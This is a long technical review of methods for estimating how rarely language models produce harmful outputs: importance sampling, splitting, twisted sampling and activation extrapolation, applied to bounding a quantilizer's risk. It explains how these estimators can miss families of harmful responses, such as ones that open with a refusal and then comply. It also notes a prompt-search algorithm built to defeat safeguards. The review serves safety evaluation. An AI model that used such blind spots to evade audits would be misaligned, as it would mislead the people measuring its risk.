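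The smallest estimates have no independent check. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method gave Phi-4 a query risk of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 60 million times lower than the upper bound from ten thousand harmless samples. If that estimate is right, direct sampling would take about 200 billion responses on average to produce one harmful example. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request was zero, which means only that the draws from the proposal contributed nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that samplers that search for rare prompts instead of rare responses also often return zero for the rarest targets.

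Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing method, tested their own version of Angell and colleagues' method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. From about a million direct samples of a small story-writing model, they estimated the probability of a toxic continuation at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues' method gave an average of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 draws each. That is 35% higher, which isn't alarming because the direct estimate rests on only 13 toxic stories. But the reported spread between runs was ±3.72 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the average, so a single run could be far off.

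The method did worse in their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, where each run had 1,024 draws. The estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. The proposal is supposed to produce harmful responses more often than the target, but it produced them for 2.3% of draws on the disinformation requests, compared with 2.6% for the target. These errors may therefore reflect how Liu and colleagues set the method up more than what it can do.

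These results all concern single responses to fixed prompts. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights for each turn, so the mismatch accumulates over turns as it does over tokens. If D is 3 nats per turn, one turn requires about 20 draws, but five turns require about 3 million. Angell and colleagues outline extensions to conversations and to models that reason before answering. The extension to conversations also requires a model of the user.

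Importance sampling over responses reduces the work needed per prompt to estimate a harm rate, but not the number of independent prompts required. To forecast the highest query risk among unseen requests, Angell and colleagues had to extrapolate from their estimates for the requests they measured.

### When the proposal misses a family of harmful responses

The most serious failure can occur on a single prompt with a perfect judge. Suppose the target has two families of harmful responses, and all responses within a family have the same weight.

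| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Weight of each response | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| Average number in 1,000 draws | 100 | 0.000001 |

The true query risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain about 100 responses from the first family and none from the second. The estimate will then be about 100 × 10⁻⁴/1,000, or 10⁻⁵, which is one-eleventh of the true risk. The standard error computed from the draws is only about 9.5% of the estimate, so the usual 95% interval is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. An evaluator would conclude that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes harm at most about 0.1% of the time, when the actual limit is 1.1%.

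The estimator is still unbiased. About one run in a million will include a response from the second family, and that response alone will add 100,000/1,000, or 100, to the estimate. A probability can't exceed 1, but adding 100 in one run out of a million contributes exactly the missing 10⁻⁴ to the long-run average. The true standard error is about 0.1, roughly 100,000 times the standard error calculated from a typical run.

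Under the condition from Beh and colleagues, fixing this would require n to be much larger than w(y)/r, which is about 900 million for the second family. Direct sampling only needs n to be much larger than 1/r, which is about 9,000. Importance sampling is therefore about 100,000 times less efficient here, even though the proposal produces harmful responses about 900 times as often as the target. Using the average in the formula eᴰ gives about 140 million draws, but a run of that size would have only a 13% chance of including the second family.

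This could happen with a shifted language model. Some harmful responses might open with a refusal and then supply the information anyway. A proposal that rarely refuses would rarely produce such an opening, so it could make these responses much less likely than they are under the target. Switching back to the target after the first few tokens wouldn't help, because the response would already have a different opening. The cross-entropy method wouldn't reveal the problem unless the exploratory draws included some of these responses.

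Liu and colleagues produced a milder version by changing the definition of harm. They tuned a proposal to find stories above a high toxicity threshold, and its estimate was within about 3% of the reference. They then reused the same draws with lower thresholds, which counted more stories as toxic. As the threshold fell, the estimate became 20%, then 36%, then 58% too low. At the lowest threshold, the reference was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ and the estimate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. An operator who broadens the definition of harm should therefore tune a new proposal. A proposal that fits the wrong part of the harmful responses from the start will have the same defect, but the operator won't have a change of definition as a reason to suspect it. Liu and colleagues also describe a newer sampler, Iterative Unalignment, which builds its proposal by adjusting the model's parameters instead of its activations. It could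 miss a family in the same way.

Engineers face this problem when they estimate how often structures fail. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test with two variables and three separate failure regions. An existing sampler missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate, while a proposal that spread its draws more widely was more likely to find it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that the bias of two adaptive samplers tended to grow as failures became rarer and samples fewer. A language model's possible responses are far more varied than the possible outcomes in a two-variable test.

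Checks based on the draws are unlikely to reveal a family of harmful responses that the draws missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance does not guarantee accuracy. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, however poorly the proposal matches the target. In one of their simulations, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small through a million draws, which gave a false impression of the actual error.

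They suggest checking instead whether one draw accounts for a large share of the total weight, but they also give a case in which this fails. The proposal chooses uniformly among N outcomes, while the target puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. If N is a million, 1,000 draws have a 99.9% chance of missing that one outcome. The weights are then all equal, so the check finds no problem even though the sample misses half of the target's probability.

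An evaluator could also check that the weights average about 1 over all the draws, including harmless ones, because Σ P(y)w(y) = Σ B(y) = 1. In the example with two families, missing the second family would lower this average by only 0.0001, which ordinary variation in the weights of harmless responses would easily hide.

### Drawing some responses from the target

A partial remedy is to draw a fixed share s of whole responses from the target B and the rest from the proposal P. Each weight is then B(y) divided by the combined probability, sB(y) + (1 − s)P(y). That probability is always at least sB(y), so no weight can exceed 1/s.

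With s = 0.1, a response from the second family has a weight of about 10 instead of 100,000. If one such response appears among 1,000 draws, it adds 0.01 to the estimate instead of 100. But only about 100 of the draws come from the target, and the chance that any of them belongs to the second family is about 1%. About 99% of runs therefore still give an estimate near 10⁻⁵ with a small apparent error.

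The remedy does give a valid upper bound, but a weak one. If a family of harmful responses has probability f under the target, each draw from the combined distribution belongs to it with probability at least sf. When n draws contain none, the 95% upper bound on f is therefore about 3/(sn), the same as sn direct samples would give. With s = 0.1, 1,000 draws give a bound of 3%, compared with 0.3% if all of them were sampled directly from the target. Bounding an unseen family at 10⁻⁸ would still take 300 million draws from the target, plus the draws from the proposal.

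Mixing token by token doesn't give a useful cap of this kind. The ratio for each token is at most 1/α, but the ratios multiply, so the weight of a 200-token response can be as high as (1/α)²⁰⁰. Even if the target supplies 90% of the mixture at every token (α = 0.9), the cap is about 1.4 billion. Switching back to the target early lowers the cap. With α = 0.5 and a switch after 10 tokens, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but the upper bound on an unseen family is still about a thousand times higher than with direct sampling.

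To do better than direct sampling, the evaluator would need a guarantee that the proposal makes every harmful response more likely. If P(y) is at least M times B(y) for every harmful y, summing over those responses gives r ≤ a/M, where a is again the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful. This is the quantilizer's cost bound applied to a different pair of distributions. With M equal to one million, 300 harmless draws from the proposal would show that a is below 1% and hence that r is below 10⁻⁸. But draws from the proposal can't establish M, because the guarantee has to cover harmful responses that nobody has seen. The guarantee would have to come from understanding how the model produces harmful responses. The cross-entropy method can't provide it, because it fits the proposal only to harmful responses it has already found.

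## Can a rare event be measured in steps?

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. An evaluator gives every output a severity score, sets a rising series of thresholds, and measures how often outputs that pass one threshold also pass the next. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of passing every threshold. The method needs no proposal model, but it needs a score that rises as outputs get closer to being harmful.

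### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Let Fₖ be the event that an output's score exceeds the k-th threshold, and let the last event, Fₘ, be the harmful one. Every output that passes a threshold has also passed the lower ones, so

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, compares this to flipping a coin. A long run of heads is very unlikely, but each further head has a probability of one half given the heads before it. Zuev describes subset simulation, a form of splitting that engineers developed to estimate how often tall buildings and bridges would fail in earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the method to the much older technique of multilevel splitting.

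The program first draws, say, 1,000 outputs and sets the first threshold so that the top 100 pass, which makes P(F₁) about 0.1. These 100 outputs are a fair but small sample of the outputs above the threshold. To get back to 1,000, the program runs a Markov chain from each one, making a sequence of random changes and keeping a change only if the result is still above the threshold. With a language model, a change can be cutting the response at a random token and having the model write the rest again. The program then sets the next threshold so that the top tenth of the new set passes, and repeats the process until at least a tenth of a set is harmful.

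Suppose this takes five thresholds and 30% of the last set is harmful. The estimate is then 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. It uses six sets of 1,000 outputs, or about 6,000 evaluations (5,500 if the program doesn't score the survivors again).

If all the samples were independent, the estimate of a factor p from n samples would have a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pn). The five factors of 0.1 would contribute 0.009 each and the last factor 0.002, giving the product a relative standard error of 22%. The table compares the work this method requires with that of direct sampling.

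| Standard error | Evaluations by splitting | Evaluations by direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,000 | 7 million |
| 10% | 28,000 | 33 million |

The samples aren't independent, though, because an output and its altered copy share text, and a rejected change leaves an exact duplicate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* identifies this dependence as the drawback of subset simulation. If 1,000 outputs from the chains are only as informative as 250 independent ones, the standard error in the example rises from 22% to about 40%, and reducing it to 10% takes nearly 100,000 evaluations. That is still hundreds of times fewer than direct sampling needs. More seriously, Clopper–Pearson bounds no longer apply. An evaluator can repeat the whole procedure and check how much the estimates vary, but this won't reveal harmful outputs that every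 run misses.

### Rare stories from a small model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used Markov chains to study TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They gave it one fixed prompt and measured the log-probability and readability index of each 100-token continuation. The index estimates the reader's age from word and sentence length. Hard-to-read text is a failure for a model that writes for children, but it isn't harm in the usual sense.

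The researchers tilted the distribution instead of setting thresholds. They multiplied each story's probability by e^(bs), where s is the score and b is the strength of the tilt. Their chains repeatedly cut a story short and had the model write a new ending. A chain always accepted a new version with a higher score, and it accepted one with a lower score with a probability that fell as the drop or the tilt grew. The researchers increased the tilt in ten stages towards each extreme, then pooled the samples and reweighted them to recover the original distribution.

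Using about 400 million tokens per property, as many as 4.2 million direct samples would use, the chains measured densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. Many of the hardest-to-read stories in the chains repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned such text quite high probability.

Dorman and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole chains, to account for correlation within each chain. They also discarded the start of every chain and any tilt at which the chains had not converged. But when they compared estimates from half of each chain with estimates from the full chain, some tail estimates differed by nearly their own value. They concluded that the tail estimates probably had the right order of magnitude. An operator relying on such an estimate would need a margin of perhaps a factor of ten.

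Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They tested the sampler on events whose probabilities they could verify, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the sampler changing little from one sample to the next, which makes isolated groups of outputs hard to reach. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result shows that a chain can fail at probabilities well above the 10⁻⁸ that a quantilizer might require.

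### RARETRAP and its artificial prompts

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to prompts instead of responses. Their method, RARETRAP, needs a way to make small changes to prompts, so it draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the numerical representations of tokens in a second model, the surrogate. A program then alters the numbers slightly to get a new prompt. (Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations, which can also be altered by small amounts.) RARETRAP needs only the target model's responses, so it works with commercial models.

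The team tested ten open-weight models for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition. They also tested the length of responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The lowest evaluation count given in the abstract, 200, comes from runs that used no splitting. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the behaviour, the program stops and reports the fraction that did. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, and Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on all 200 prompts. The runs that used splitting took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

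For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the program chose thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and a tenth of the responses in the current set passed each one. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The run took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have contained about one response of that length. The lowest estimate in the main results was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 23,000 times the required rate of 10⁻⁸.

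Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times on each of four cases and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four cases, the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

They also say the results are not rates to expect in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens that few users would type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and can greatly change the estimate. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. To validate a base distribution, an evaluator would need a similar way of making small changes to realistic prompts.

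### Splitting unfinished responses

A program can also concentrate on promising responses before they are finished. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a "twist function" to predict how likely a partial response is to end in the event of interest. The program extends many partial responses at once, copies those that score well on the twist function and drops others.

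Suppose 1% of responses begin with a risky phrase, and 10% of those turn out harmful, as do 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The query risk is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.001. Among 1,000 partial responses, about ten will contain the risky phrase. A perfect twist function assigns those ten a value of 0.1 and the others 10⁻⁵. If we resample 1,000 partial responses in proportion to these values, about 990 will have the risky opening, and about 99 of those will become harmful, compared with about one if we had sampled 1,000 responses directly.

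The program corrects for the copying by multiplying two averages. The first is the average twist value before copying, about 0.001. The second is the average of H divided by the twist value at the end, where H is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The second average is about 1 here, so the estimate is 0.001. If the twist function had wrongly given the risky opening a value of 0.2, the first average would have doubled and the second would have halved, leaving their product unchanged. The estimate is unbiased whatever the twist function predicts, but a bad twist function makes it vary greatly between runs.

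The method can also give an upper bound on the query risk, r, if the evaluator has one response drawn at random from the model's own harmful responses. Zhao and colleagues run the sampler with such a response included, which tends to push the estimate up instead of down. The reciprocal of that estimate averages at most 1/r, so by Markov's inequality r is below 20 times the estimate in at least 95% of runs. Unlike the checks on importance weights, this would often reveal a family of harmful responses that the sampler had missed, because the included response might well belong to it. But obtaining that response by direct sampling takes 1/r attempts on average, or 100 million at a query risk of 10⁻⁸. A response found by a targeted search wouldn't work, since the search may favour the same kinds of harm as the sampler.

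Zhao and colleagues report that their method effectively sampled undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. But it did poorly when Liu and colleagues used it to estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B answers harmful requests. With 1,024 draws per run, its estimates were 54% too low for disinformation and 79% too low for hate and harassment. For illegal goods, it found no harmful responses, although direct sampling would have found two or three per run at the reference rate of 1 in 400. One likely difficulty is that training a twist function requires examples of the event, which are scarce when the event is rare.

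Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, doesn't train anything. At set points it sorts the partial responses into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total probability equally among them. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. The choice of grouping has a large effect on efficiency, as their test on toxic stories shows:

| How the program grouped partial stories | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
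|---|---|
| By activations at first, then by toxicity score | 1.0 to 2.2 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

The toxicity score is a poor guide early on because a story's opening rarely contains anything toxic, even if the ending will. Grouping by the model's activations worked better, but the best version only halved the number of samples needed. On the harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 14% to 26%. The method was also more robust than importance sampling when the researchers broadened the definition of toxicity. The versions that began with activations stayed within 3% of the reference.

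### Milestones in tests of AI agents

Evaluators have also used multiplication to test whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024. They divided each task into ordered milestones, prepared a starting state for each milestone, and ran an agent ten times from every state. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all forty runs.

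Forty failures at the complete task would show, with 97.5% confidence, only that the success rate is below 8.8%. If the forty runs are instead split into ten at each of four milestones, the upper bound at each milestone is 8.8% at the same confidence level. The product of the four bounds is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000, which is more than a thousand times lower for the same number of runs.

How much this method helps depends on the states the evaluator prepares. Højmark and colleagues (2024) reported that such estimates can be lower than an agent's true success rate. An agent may find a route that skips a milestone, or may reach one in a better position than the evaluator prepared.

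Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which every factor is right but the product is wrong. Suppose a hidden condition makes an agent succeed at everything in 1% of attempts and fail at everything in the rest. Testing two milestones on separate attempts will show a 1% success rate for each, giving a product of 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes the task 1 time in 100. Splitting avoids this mistake by starting the second stage from attempts that passed the first, all of which have the hidden condition. An evaluator who tested a language model on partial responses written by hand would lose that protection.

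For the product to give a valid bound, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require the agent's success rate from each prepared state to be at least as high as its success rate after any history it could have in deployment. The tests can't check this. Even when it holds, the bound depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. For the record of forty failures, they calculate that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts at individual milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

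### Harm without warning signs

Splitting saves work only if some harmless outputs are recognizably closer to harm than others. Length works this way: if the rare event is a response of 20,000 tokens, a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to it than one of 800. But Yang and colleagues point out that many failures are yes-or-no events, such as an agent deleting important data. If a judge gives almost every response a score of zero, the program can't pick out a top tenth. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias the estimates even when the score is length. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother substitute that correlates with the property of interest.

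The ideal substitute is the probability that a partial response will end in harm, which is also the ideal twist function. Yang and colleagues explain that calculating it exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens. Its value before the first token is the query risk, so anyone who could calculate it would not need splitting. Learning it from examples is difficult because harmful responses are scarce, which is also a problem when training a twist function.

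An imperfect substitute can make the program miss some harmful responses. As with importance sampling, these could include responses that open with a refusal and then supply the information, because a score that measures compliance may put them below the first threshold. The earlier events then no longer contain the whole harmful event, so the product leaves out these responses however many samples the program draws. Weighted ensemble sampling is less vulnerable because it keeps some responses in every group. With ten groups of equal size, no response can count for more than ten times what it would in direct sampling, so a poor grouping is less likely to produce a large hidden error.

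For a quantilizer, the quality of the score makes a very large difference. Suppose six successive thresholds each pass a tenth of the outputs that reach them, and none of the 1,000 outputs sampled above the sixth is harmful. If these samples were independent and the six factors exact, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful output above that threshold would be 10⁻⁶ × 3/1,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁹. This would take 6,400 evaluations, while direct sampling would need a billion for the same bound. But for harmful outputs that score below the first threshold, the only evidence is the initial 1,000 ordinary samples, which give an upper bound of 0.3%.

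## Can the probability be read from a model's activations?

Unlike importance sampling and splitting, activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare harmful output without producing one. An evaluator runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to its activations or token scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would lead to the harmful output. In principle, this could estimate the probability of a family of harmful responses that every search had missed.

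In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two methods of this kind with two importance samplers. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton asked how often small language models rank a chosen token first when the prompt comes from a known distribution. They ran the models at temperature 0, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. If Mᵢ(x) is the score a model gives token i after prompt x, the quantity to estimate is the probability that Mₜ(x) exceeds Mᵢ(x) for every token i other than the chosen token t.

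The three models had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight prompt distributions produced prompts of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently. One produced hexadecimal strings, another joined fragments of Python code, and a third listed English words in random order. None of them resembled a real user's request.

To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution. They randomly chose up to 256 tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a range that includes the rate of 10⁻⁸ that a quantilizer might require. They limited each estimation method to about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token of frequency 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a less than 0.01% chance for a token of frequency 10⁻⁹.

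### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Both importance samplers change the distribution of prompts so that the chosen token ranks first more often, then reweight the results. They decide which prompts to favour using the gradient of the chosen token's score, which gives a linear estimate of how replacing one prompt token with another would change that score.

Independent-token gradient importance sampling adjusts the token probabilities at each position in the prompt separately. The program multiplies each candidate token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here s is the token's estimated average effect on the chosen token's score, and T controls how strongly the program favours tokens that raise that score. The average effects and the prompts drawn depend on each other, so the program draws 256 prompts, updates the effects, and repeats this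 256 times. The final estimate is the average of the importance-sampling estimates from all the rounds.

This method misses interactions between tokens. If the chosen token's score is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no single token at either position raises the score by itself. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling avoids this by multiplying the probability of a whole prompt by e^(M/T), where M is the chosen token's actual score after that prompt. The program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk (a Markov chain) through prompts. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes it visit prompts in proportion to their reweighted probabilities over the long run.

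Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and used the next 2,048. This gave 65,536 prompts for the estimate but took 50% more runs than the nominal budget.

### Fitting a bell curve

The simpler activation method, Gaussian logit difference, needs only the model's token scores (logits). For each sampled prompt, it records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. It then assumes these gaps follow a bell curve and calculates the probability that a gap is zero or less.

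Suppose the chosen token's score is 10 points below the top score on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The token reaches the top score only if the gap shrinks by five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ under a normal distribution. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution: Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ with the same average and standard deviation, about 2,300 times as much.

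In the experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact bell-curve formula with a similar one that has four adjustable constants. They fitted the constants to the reference values, so even this baseline used some information from the true answers.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its final token scores. It collects these for n = 65,536 prompts and whitens them (rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated). It then picks one direction and splits each prompt's activations into a component *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.

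The program next pairs the a from each prompt with the b from every prompt, including its own. This turns n real sets of activations into n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the chosen token would come first.

For a fixed b, the values of a that put the chosen token first form a single interval, so the program can sort the values of a once and look up how many fall in each interval instead of checking every pair. It can also reuse the same 65,536 runs for every chosen token, whereas the importance samplers need new runs for each one.

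Suppose the chosen token comes first only when a and b are both unusually large, each of which happens for one prompt in 10,000. If they are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁸, and only about one set of 65,536 prompts in 1,500 would contain an example. But a typical set contains between six and seven large values of a and as many of b. Recombination produces about 43 synthetic examples from these, and 43 divided by 4.3 billion is 10⁻⁸. (The 43 examples share a few values, so the standard error is about 55%, not the 15% that 43 independent examples would give.)

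The calculation fails if a and b are not independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, suppose four prompts have (a, b) values of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The correlation is zero, but a and b are never large together. Recombination produces the pair (2, 2) in one of 16 combinations, which gives an estimated probability of 6% for something that may never happen.

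The opposite error, underestimating the probability, is more serious for a quantilizer. In the earlier example, suppose b is large for 10% of the prompts on which a is large. The true probability is then 10⁻⁵, but recombination still gives about 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times too low. The overlap would barely affect the correlation, and there is a 52% chance that none of the 65,536 prompts would reveal the mistake.

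The number of samples the method needs also depends on the choice of direction. Wu and Hilton calculated this number for the case where a and b are two independent normal variables. If the outcome depends equally on both, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 32,000 samples. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes 100,000, and if only one of them matters, it takes a billion, the same as direct sampling. Because a is a single number and b has 511 dimensions, b has almost all the influence on the outcome for most directions. Wu and Hilton used the direction of the shortest whitened vector that would make the chosen token rank first.

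### How the four methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate r̂ against the true probability r with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, and is zero when they are equal. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For estimates off by a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

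Several of the methods often returned an estimate of zero, which gives an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing the constants a, b and c for each method and prompt distribution to minimize the loss. To limit overfitting, they scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. The table gives the average loss across the eight prompt distributions. The first row is the loss from giving every token the same best-fitting estimate, which represents direct sampling with this budget.

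| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat both activation methods, and all four beat direct sampling, though the bell-curve fit did so only by a small margin. Quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss in one of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them.

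Even the best results are not very accurate. An evaluator would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 4 times too low, or if they were all about 11 times too high. Performance also varied a lot between prompt distributions, with the random walk's loss on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

More samples alone would not fix quadratic logit decomposition. When Wu and Hilton ran it with a much larger budget, its performance improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because an uneven split between a and b would matter less as the sample grew.

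### The zero estimates and the calibration

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Choosing its constants requires the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have. The adjustment also hides the importance samplers' main weakness by turning an estimate of zero into a plausible small number.

They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so that the raw estimates can be compared. For a true probability r and an estimate r̂, it is

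∫ (t − r)/(t + δ)^α dt, with t running from r to r̂.

The small constant δ keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high. At α = 2 it is nearly five times as large, and at α = 3 it is 100 times as large. With α = 2 and δ = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by r^(α−2) so that an error of a given factor counts about equally for common and rare tokens. For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest an α between 3 and 6 and extra weight on the rarest events.

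They also developed a new estimator that applies splitting to activations. It draws 65,536 real sets of activations, whitens them, and assumes that each coordinate independently follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It starts with 2,000 of the real sets and scores each by how far the chosen token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. In each round of splitting, it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and makes 900 small random changes to each copy, guided by the gradient of the assumed distribution. An event of probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 rounds. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt.

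The table compares the four methods on Wu and Hilton's test, without the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu found an error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition that made the method perform worse, so they used a corrected version.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
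| Independent-token importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The ranking reverses Wu and Hilton's, with both activation methods far ahead of both importance samplers. Much of the gap comes from the estimates of zero. At α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a token of true probability 10⁻⁸ adds a penalty of about 30,000. That penalty depends on δ, so the size of the gap partly reflects the choice of δ. Still, estimating zero for an event that happens would be a serious failure in a safety argument.

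### Which estimator suits a quantilizer?

Underestimates matter most for a quantilizer, so the relevant columns are those for α = 2. Quadratic logit decomposition performs best in them because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk might prefer it, while evaluators who also want to avoid false alarms might prefer splitting.

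A method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate some probabilities, so its estimates aren't upper bounds. On hexadecimal prompts with the two-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition had an average loss of about 14,600 at α = 2. Overestimates can't explain this, because even a 1,000-fold overestimate gives a loss of only about 6. The method must have put some probabilities far too low, and an evaluator without the true values couldn't have told which ones.

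Repeating an estimate wouldn't reveal its error. Parulekar and Liu ran both activation methods five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and prompt distribution. The splitting runs typically agreed to within about 25%, and the quadratic logit decomposition runs agreed more closely. But the errors varied much more between tokens, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for splitting and 0.6 to 1.8 for quadratic logit decomposition.

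The largest errors in splitting seem to come from the assumed shape of the distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied this shape for 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Assumed distribution of each activation | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | 0% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
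| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Bell curve | 92% |

With two other prompt distributions, the choice made little difference. Allowing the activations to be extreme together, instead of independently, also removed the failures that remained at five degrees of freedom. Parulekar and Liu had chosen five degrees of freedom by testing on tokens common enough to check by direct sampling, but some estimates for rarer tokens still failed.

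The reference values are also uncertain. A token of probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable tokens, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5, though it still did better on most of the rarer tokens that remained. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token.

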